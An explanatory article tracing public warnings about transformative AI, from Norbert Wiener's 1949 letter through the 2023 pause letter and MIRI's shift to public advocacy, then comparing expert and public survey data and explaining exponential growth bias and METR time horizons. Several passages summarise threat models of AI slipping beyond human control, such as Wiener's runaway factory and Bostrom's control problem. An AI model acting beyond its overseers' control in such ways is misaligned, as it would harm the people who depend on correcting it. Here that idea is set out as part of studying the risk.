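# Warning the Public About Transformative AI Before Its Effects Are Visible

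## What a public warning must achieve, and how AI researchers came to give one

In a public warning about artificial intelligence (AI), people who expect AI to change society drastically try to tell everyone else before the change is obvious. Mathematicians gave such warnings in the 1940s. For most of the decades since, the people who took the matter most seriously talked mainly to one another and to other researchers. A sustained effort to reach voters and their representatives began only in 2023. Some of the people giving these warnings expect mass unemployment and others expect human extinction, but many of them also think AI could bring great prosperity if its builders take enough care.

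*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, put the phrase into use with Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It applied the phrase to AI that would set off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. This is a stricter condition, since AI could transform an economy and still be worse than people at many things. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so it includes futures in which people survive but never regain control of their own affairs.

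A *timeline* is a forecast of when a given level of AI ability will arrive. In the autumn of 2023, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people in all areas. MIRI reported a median answer of 9 years and a mean of 14.6. The mean was higher partly because one researcher answered 52 years.

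### The steps of a warning

A public warning depends on six steps to do any good. Someone has to form an expectation of what AI will do, decide to speak about it, and turn it into a message that other people can follow. The message needs a speaker whom the audience has some reason to heed, the audience has to believe it, and people in a position to do something have to act. A warning can fail at any of these steps. If the expectation is wrong, success at the later steps makes matters worse. People may believe a warning completely and see nothing they could do about it. They may also misunderstand the message. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the organisation's definition misunderstood it, and that their confusion was understandable.

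One early warning contains all six steps in a couple of pages. In 1949, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to the leader of the American car workers' union about automatic machinery (Wiener, 1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). He had recently published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener expected small, cheap computers, connected to instruments and motors, to bring about "the factory without employees", and guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years. If a war forced industry to replace mobilised workers, he thought large-scale unemployment might come within two years.

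A large corporation had just asked Wiener for advice on building such machines. Wiener refused, then decided that refusing was not enough, because the ideas were "very much in the air" and somebody else would supply them. The letter began by explaining who Wiener was, which a union leader could not be expected to know. Near the end, Wiener said that Reuther need not take any of this on a "momentary say-so" and offered to set out the technical and social case in full. Wiener proposed that the union either take part in making the machines and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the ideas altogether, and offered to back either course without pay.

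Wiener admits in the letter that earlier approaches to the unions had got nowhere. This one did little better. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, his outreach never led to the coordinated planning he thought society would need. The same account suggests that his forecast was partly right. More than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, which began in the 1960s. But automation does not seem to have raised unemployment nearly as much over longer periods and across the whole economy.

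Wiener wrote another warning that year, when the *New York Times* invited him to summarize his views on the coming machine age. Its Sunday editor, Lester Markel, disliked the draft and asked for a rewrite. Wiener supplied one, but the *Times* never published it. *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949) remained in MIT's archives until an independent scholar found it in December 2012.

### Decades of talking to specialists

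Wiener kept trying to warn the public. In his 1956 autobiography, he recalled deciding to move from great secrecy about his work to great publicity. At a dinner for managers in New York, he gave what TIME's *Come the Revolution* called his "standard warning", that automatic factories might arrive faster than society could provide for the people they replaced. The magazine noted that others had dismissed him as an alarmist before, but that nobody laughed this time. But a vice president of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, assured the diners that his company had not built a Frankenstein's monster and that people adopt new tools gradually.

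The worry at that dinner was about jobs. Others voiced a different worry early on, that people might lose control of machines cleverer than themselves. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, who asked in a 1951 BBC radio talk where humanity would be if machines came to think "more intelligently than we do". Turing did not ask his listeners to do anything about it.

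In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) explained how this worry could come true. He drew on programs that had learned to beat their own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. People can criticise what a machine does, but if it works much faster than they can follow, their criticism may come too late to be of use. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. So whoever starts such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Wiener also complained that the public's attitude to machines rested on "an imperfect understanding" of how modern ones work. However, he was writing mostly for scientists, and he asked them to use their imagination to examine where the new powers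 might lead before rushing to employ them.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, took the argument further and asked for nearly the opposite. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) said that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". The outcome would depend on how the machines handled things, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

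Good's best-known statement of the idea came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity (passage reproduced in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. But the paper was not a call to stop, since Good opened it by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Its first audiences were also specialists. According to flyingpenguin's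 *Good 1964*, the text grew out of talks at a 1962 conference on biocommunications and a 1963 meeting of electrical engineers.

MIRI also began by trying to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon concluded that this assumption was wrong. By about 2003 the organisation had turned to what is now called alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it built communities of people interested in existential risk, and from 2013 it concentrated on technical research.

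MIRI later wrote that throughout those years its outreach went mostly to people who might do relevant technical work. One reason was that if the danger was an unsolved research problem, the people to tell were those who could help solve it. The other was that MIRI thought an international agreement to hold AI back would be so hard to reach and enforce that a technical solution seemed more promising. Reticence probably also played a part. In a later document, MIRI wrote that many people who knew about the risk had kept largely silent over the years or talked only to other insiders.

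In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote for a wider readership. He argued that people might be unable to correct a machine much more capable than themselves once it was running, so its makers would have to solve the problem of control beforehand. The book sold well outside universities, but it called for work by specialists. Bostrom thought that highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but that making them safe was hard enough that serious research should start at once. The entrepreneur Elon Musk soon gave $10 million for such research, including $1.5 million for a centre that Bostrom directed. Readers without technical training or a fortune to give could do little, even if they agreed with the book.

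### The letter and the statement of 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and of the stronger model GPT-4 the following March, put capable AI in front of millions of people. Days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The letter was public but addressed to AI companies. It asked them to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said the pause should be verifiable and include all the key developers. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to a pause quickly.

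The signatories wanted companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors. Meanwhile, they wanted policymakers to set up regulators for AI, track large stocks of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. OpenAI had itself written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the signatories said that point had come.

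When the letter became public at the end of March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories. They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. It listed dangers ranging from propaganda and job losses to the "loss of control of our civilization", so people with quite different worries could sign it.

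The second public text of that spring, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is one sentence long. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and goes on to rank that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no request for a pause or a law, and has no addressee. The organisers explained that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many shared the concern. *Common knowledge* is something that everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. Two professors who privately fear extinction may each keep quiet to avoid looking eccentric, but if both sign a public list, each can see that the other shares the concern.

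The sentence committed nobody to a policy, so people targeted by the March letter could sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, but leaders from Meta had not. In the release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, went somewhat further than the sentence by calling for global action on the scale of past cooperation over nuclear war. He said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place".

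### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI's leaders changed course after these events. They had become more pessimistic about a technical solution. Nate Soares, then the executive director, had already written in 2020 that the research push of 2017 had "largely failed", and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they had expected. The leaders had also become more hopeful about politics. In March 2023, Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in *TIME*, and the piece was the magazine's most-read page for a week. MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum on AI, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

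MIRI therefore made broad public communication and policy change its "new top priority", according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It hoped governments would agree to halt frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, "for a very long time". In its strategy update, MIRI wrote that such efforts seemed very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

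Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the same update, arguing that research remained the organisation's real strength. Thiergart wanted to aim technical arguments at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies, rather than philosophical arguments at the public, and expected more from a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years.

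In May 2024, Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* listed the audiences MIRI wanted to reach. Policymakers and their staff came first because they could pass laws. The people who advise policymakers came next, particularly those with a background in national security. The general public mattered because elected politicians want to please it. MIRI also planned to keep talking to technical people, partly because they would hold its arguments to a high standard.

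MIRI's main request was for governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. As a lesser step, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous projects if they later decided to. It asked ordinary readers to vote with the risk in mind and to talk about it with friends and family, and it asked those who had known about the risk for years but said little to reconsider. Gretta Duleba, who managed the communications team, wrote that MIRI had considered and rejected advice from several people to take a more diplomatic tone. Many organisations were already taking a pragmatic approach, and according to Duleba, many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public.

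### From a pause to a prohibition

The strategy promised, among other things, a short book for general audiences, with a longer online reference for the detail. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. They asked governments to stop the attempt by international agreement, and asked other readers to press politicians for such an agreement. Bostrom had described a similar danger in his book eleven years earlier, but he expected different people to deal with it.

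A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* for signature. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's 2023 pause letter had asked companies for a six-month pause, whereas this ban has no end date and requires the public's consent before it is lifted. The statement does not specify who should impose the ban or how to measure consent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed both texts, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

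The organisers had also recruited signatories from well beyond computer science. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Hinton and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The institute's own release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, listed evangelical leaders, a papal adviser, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and several actors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Anyone could sign, and by July 2026 the count stood at 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition.

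Campaign groups have tried to get people to do more than sign statements. ControlAI, which works mainly in Britain and North America, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The group helps members of the public write to their representatives, and it briefs lawmakers directly because it believes most of them have never heard of the subject. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024, and over 125 in the UK and 30 in Canada support its campaign. It also works with journalists and video creators. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules in the United States.

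Some campaigners prefer to start with concerns closer to people's daily lives than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) propose asking the public to put pressure on politicians over AI's effects on jobs and children, in the hope that the resulting laws will also reduce the larger risks. Other writers have mostly described what they expect to happen, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and the 2026 essay "Something Big Is Happening".

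## How expert and public expectations differ

Expectations about AI can vary in three separate ways: whether people expect it to do good or harm, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how much they expect to change and how soon. Experts are more hopeful than the public on the whole, and most of the public has noticed AI and dislikes what it sees. Until recently, both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. People who warn about AI often blur these distinctions by describing alarmed experts and a public that has not noticed.

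### Hope and worry

The closest comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which asked both groups many of the same questions in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 76% of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Among the public, 43% expected AI to harm them, and the remaining third were unsure.

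The public was also more pessimistic about work. 64% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts, and 56% were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts. But the groups agreed about some dangers. About two-thirds of each were highly concerned that AI would give people inaccurate information, and 55% of each were highly concerned about biased decisions. Majorities of both feared that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much, so experts who are hopeful about AI may well want the same laws as voters who are worried about it.

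Few of these experts may have had any involvement with the most advanced AI systems. Pew listed authors and presenters from 21 conferences, some of them on business, policy, social science or ethics, and surveyed those who lived in the United States and confirmed that they worked on AI. Nobody has a reliable census of AI experts, so Pew could not weight the answers to match the profession, and the results describe only the people who replied. The results depend a good deal on the mix of experts. Among them, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, so a sample with more women would have looked more like the public. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies.

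In a later Pew survey, conducted in June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, in the months after ChatGPT's release, and has hardly changed since. Between 2024 and 2026, however, it rose from 39% to 55% among people under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64, so the younger group is now more concerned than the older one.

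Americans have continued to grow more pessimistic about jobs. In the same survey, 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, seven points more than in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a higher figure, 79%, for a period half as long. The response options may partly explain why the shorter period has the higher figure, because Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that 14% of people chose "not sure". Neither organisation asked how many jobs would go, so someone who expects AI to remove one job in fifty gives the same answer as someone who expects it to remove nearly all of them.

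Most Americans are aware of AI. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US survey from June and July, 76% of adults had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, and only 5% nothing at all. Asked about its effect on the country over ten years, 39% expected a negative one and 18% a positive one. Frequent users were evenly split, at 29% each, while 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative effect. Gallup found that 70% of Americans call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI. In October 2026, a month after a new round of warnings, Fortune reported on an Associated Press poll in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

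Most people do not think AI is overhyped. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that 36% of the public thought people were making a smaller deal of AI than it really is, while only 21% thought they were making a bigger one. Experts and the public also disagree about how often Americans interact with AI. Nearly 80% of experts thought Americans do so several times a day or almost constantly, but only 27% of adults said they did. Yam noted that people do not always know when they are dealing with AI, so the experts may be partly right.

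Wiblin asked whether people are simply nervous about anything new. Yam answered that they had been more relaxed about the internet. In 1999, when around 40% of Americans were online, 62% told Pew that they liked having access to so much information. Yam warned that the comparison was rough, partly because people chose to use the internet, whereas they often encounter AI without choosing to.

### The chance of catastrophe

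A researcher who thinks AI will probably do a great deal of good may also think there is some chance that it will kill everyone. Pew's questions about benefit and concern do not measure how common that view is. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers directly for probabilities in October 2023. These researchers had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and were a narrower and more technical group than Pew's.

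One version of their question asked, without setting a date, how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half of them put the risk at 5% or lower, while a minority gave answers high enough to raise the mean to more than three times the median.

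*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the version of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. For the version where the share was 51.4%, the median must have been at least 10%, double the figure above. It would be a mistake to treat either figure as the field's considered view.

Some researchers doubt that such numbers are worth much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one who ignored the invitation and suspected that the people who replied were more junior or keener to be heard. Grace and colleagues had checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told the magazine that he did not think most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". His objection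 is harder to answer, because there are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to calculate a rate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly objects that a percentage lends scientific authority to a guess. But even guesses show what researchers believe, which is what a survey of expectations is meant to measure.

In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a University College London team reports asking more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most, and concludes that few were fixated on extinction. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that 3% named existential risk. This figure is compatible with the 5%, though the two seem to conflict, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. The question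 asked for one worry, so a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction, and is nearly certain that AI will flood the world with false information, could reasonably name the second.

Researchers' views on pace are more evenly divided. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The questions differ, so the results are only weak evidence that opinion has changed.

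The estimates that reach the news are often much higher than the survey medians. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both chose to speak, as did the 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. We can't tell from the signatures how many of their colleagues disagreed.

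Before an event at Harvard University about existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience a version of the 2023 question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, around ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to selection in who attends such an event, and also to a change in the question's wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

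IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey of American national security professionals. 61% of them thought the probability of catastrophe was at least as high as the level that, in their own view, would affect whether the United States should keep pushing for leadership in AI.

The American polls described above measured how worried people were, not what probabilities they assigned. A Swedish survey came a little closer to measuring probability. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked whether AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, and 34% of respondents said it would. This does not mean they saw a 34% chance of extinction, since each person could only answer yes or no, and people might survive a loss of control. Still, a third of a national sample accepted an idea that many campaigners think they have to introduce.

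### How much will change, and how soon

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be a very large change, though arguably smaller than the industrial revolution, the standard for transformative AI.

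The median doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. The institute asked them how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter put it at 30% or less, so there was no single expert view for the public to believe.

Researchers' forecasts can also be inconsistent. Those in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. But when Grace and colleagues asked when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, the equivalent date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that was better at every task should be able to do every job. Most of the gap of nearly 70 years probably comes from the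 wording of the questions. Slow adoption cannot easily explain it, because the question about occupations was about what would be possible, not what employers would do.

Unusually, the Swedish survey asked ordinary people for dates. Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and about a quarter replied. Respondents said whether they thought AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when.

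| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| AI performing all jobs as well as people | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

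Most Swedes expected AI to transform medicine and not much else, and 72% thought it would never do every job. Comparing that answer with the researchers' date of 2047 probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the Swedish question is closer to the one about occupations, for which the researchers' date was 2116. Few of the people who said "never" can have been thinking that far ahead.

More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do all jobs as well as people, although superintelligence would seem to require the more capable machine. Perhaps some pictured a superintelligence that could not do physical work, such as mending a roof. Others may have drawn their answers from films. Yam also noticed the influence of films in America, where a notable share of people who described the risks of AI in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: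 A Space Odyssey*.

Ignorance does not seem to explain the low expectations. Among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect it slightly later. Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted their respondents into three groups by their pattern of answers. People with higher education were more likely to be in the largest group, which expected medical advances and few serious harms.

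### More worried, but expecting less

The public worries more about AI than experts do while expecting less of the technology. This is possible because worry depends on who stands to gain or lose, and how much say they have, at least as much as on how powerful the technology becomes. Suppose a bookkeeper expects software to remove a tenth of the office jobs in town over the next 20 years, including the bookkeeper's own. A researcher expects AI to do most of the world's work in the same period, cure many diseases and make everyone richer. The bookkeeper is more concerned than excited, and the researcher the reverse, even though the researcher expects a far larger change.

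Pew found that the public was much more likely than experts to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs overall, but 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. People who expect that loss must believe that AI will learn to drive a truck. Gallup found something similar in 2026. Nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within a decade, yet Americans rated AI as worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and medical advice. Many people seem to expect employers to replace workers with something cheaper but worse.

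People may also expect the harm to fall on somebody else. In the Annenberg survey of February and March 2026, 29% of American adults worried that AI might cost them their job or some of their hours, 41% did not, and nearly all the rest were not working. People like these would learn little from a message that AI is dangerous. They have heard less, or believed less, about how capable AI may become and how soon.

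### How the forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He used several questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which the institute had put to experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Things they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months.

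One question concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. On this question, the expert and public forecasts were much closer to each other than to the actual score.

Forecasters made the same mistake about longer tasks. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time. The panel used a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected this stricter time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

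The largest error was probably in mathematics. More than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences answered a survey in December 2024. Their median estimate for AI's first solution to an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If that solution is correct, the median estimate was about 28 years too late on a question close to the researchers' own subject.

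Todd is not a neutral judge. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and he later joined the panel. But he judged his own forecasts harshly, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. A more serious limitation is that most of his examples are test scores and company revenues, which can rise quickly without changing most people's lives. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by this point.

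## Why people discount a change they cannot yet see

Many of the forecasters in Todd's review follow AI for a living, and they still expected too little. Some of them probably weighed the evidence sensibly and turned out to be wrong. But psychologists have found two habits that could make people underrate or ignore a coming change even when the evidence for it is good. When experimenters ask people to continue a series that grows by repeated doubling, most guess far too low. People who notice a possible danger when they are with others also tend to wait for someone else to react. The two habits need different remedies, because someone who follows the arithmetic may still not want to be the first to react. People may also discount a change for other reasons, such as a wish to avoid thoughts of death, which could weaken messages about extinction.

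### Misjudged growth

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated doubling. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people short series of numbers or graphs and asked them to extend them by intuition. In one series, a pollution index was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and subjects had to estimate its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Someone who added the latest yearly rise, 93, five more times would say 613.

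Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that it was not unusual for two-thirds of their subjects to give less than a tenth of the correct figure, which for this series would be less than 2,200. The answers fitted a model in which people perceive too low a growth rate and then scale up the result by a fixed factor to compensate, so they did not follow a straight line exactly. This correction may work a few steps ahead, but no fixed factor can make up for too low a growth rate over many steps.

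The error was larger for faster growth, and also when the experimenters added a constant to every number in the series, which makes the early growth harder to notice. Many of the statistics people might check for the effects of AI have this form. National output and total employment, for example, are large and fairly steady, and whatever AI adds or removes is at first small by comparison. Similarly, in an old riddle, duckweed doubles its area every day and covers a pond on day 30. On day 25 it covers only about 3% of the water, so the pond still looks nearly clear.

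Wagenaar and Sagaria found that neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with things that grow improved people's estimates. Wagenaar and Timmers reported in 1978 that more data did not help either (*Extrapolation of Exponential Time Series Is Not Enhanced by Having More Data Points*).

Later researchers found the same bias outside the laboratory. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) measured it in a representative sample of Americans, who were paid for accurate answers. About a third answered as though interest did not compound at all. People with a stronger bias had accumulated less wealth, and a simple graphical aid made no difference to the answers. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans perceived the growth of coronavirus infections as roughly linear (*Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus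 Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*).

This time, however, instruction helped. People whom Lammers and colleagues told to avoid the bias gave higher estimates and were more willing to support social distancing. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*, reduced the error by describing the same epidemic in terms of doubling times instead of growth rates. The bias is hard to remove, but people's answers depend partly on how the question is worded.

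None of these experiments was about AI. Their participants either saw a series or knew that something was growing, whereas most people who expect little from AI have probably never seen its progress as a series. They may have tried a chatbot, noticed its mistakes and assumed that next year's would make similar ones. Exponential growth bias therefore explains low forecasts better among people who follow the trend than among those who have never heard of it.

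### A time horizon that doubles

People who argue that AI is improving exponentially often point to a graph by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems. The graph plots the time horizons of successive AI models against their release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wrote in 2025 that many people first come across the argument for AI's importance through METR's test.

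METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance. The horizon reflects how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

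A model succeeds about half the time on tasks near its horizon, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 3.6 months. The table compares its growth with what two people expect. One sees it grow from one hour to two and expects it to gain another hour every 3.6 months. The other knows it doubles but thinks each doubling takes seven months.

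| Months from the start | Doubling every 3.6 months | Straight line | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 3.6 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 7.2 | 4 hours | 3 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 10.8 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 14.4 | 16 hours | 5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 21.6 | 64 hours | 7 hours | 8.5 hours |

After 14.4 months the horizon is 16 hours. Someone who extrapolates in a straight line expects five hours, and someone who understands doubling but has the wrong rate expects even less, a little over four. Knowing that growth is exponential doesn't help much if the rate is wrong.

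METR has published both of these rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It also used a new set of tasks, some of which take people much longer than the old ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

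Comparing a result on the new tasks with an earlier result on the old tasks does not give a reliable growth rate, because two sets of tasks that take people the same time can differ in difficulty for AI. The old set had become too easy to measure the best models well. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on the old set were unreliable.

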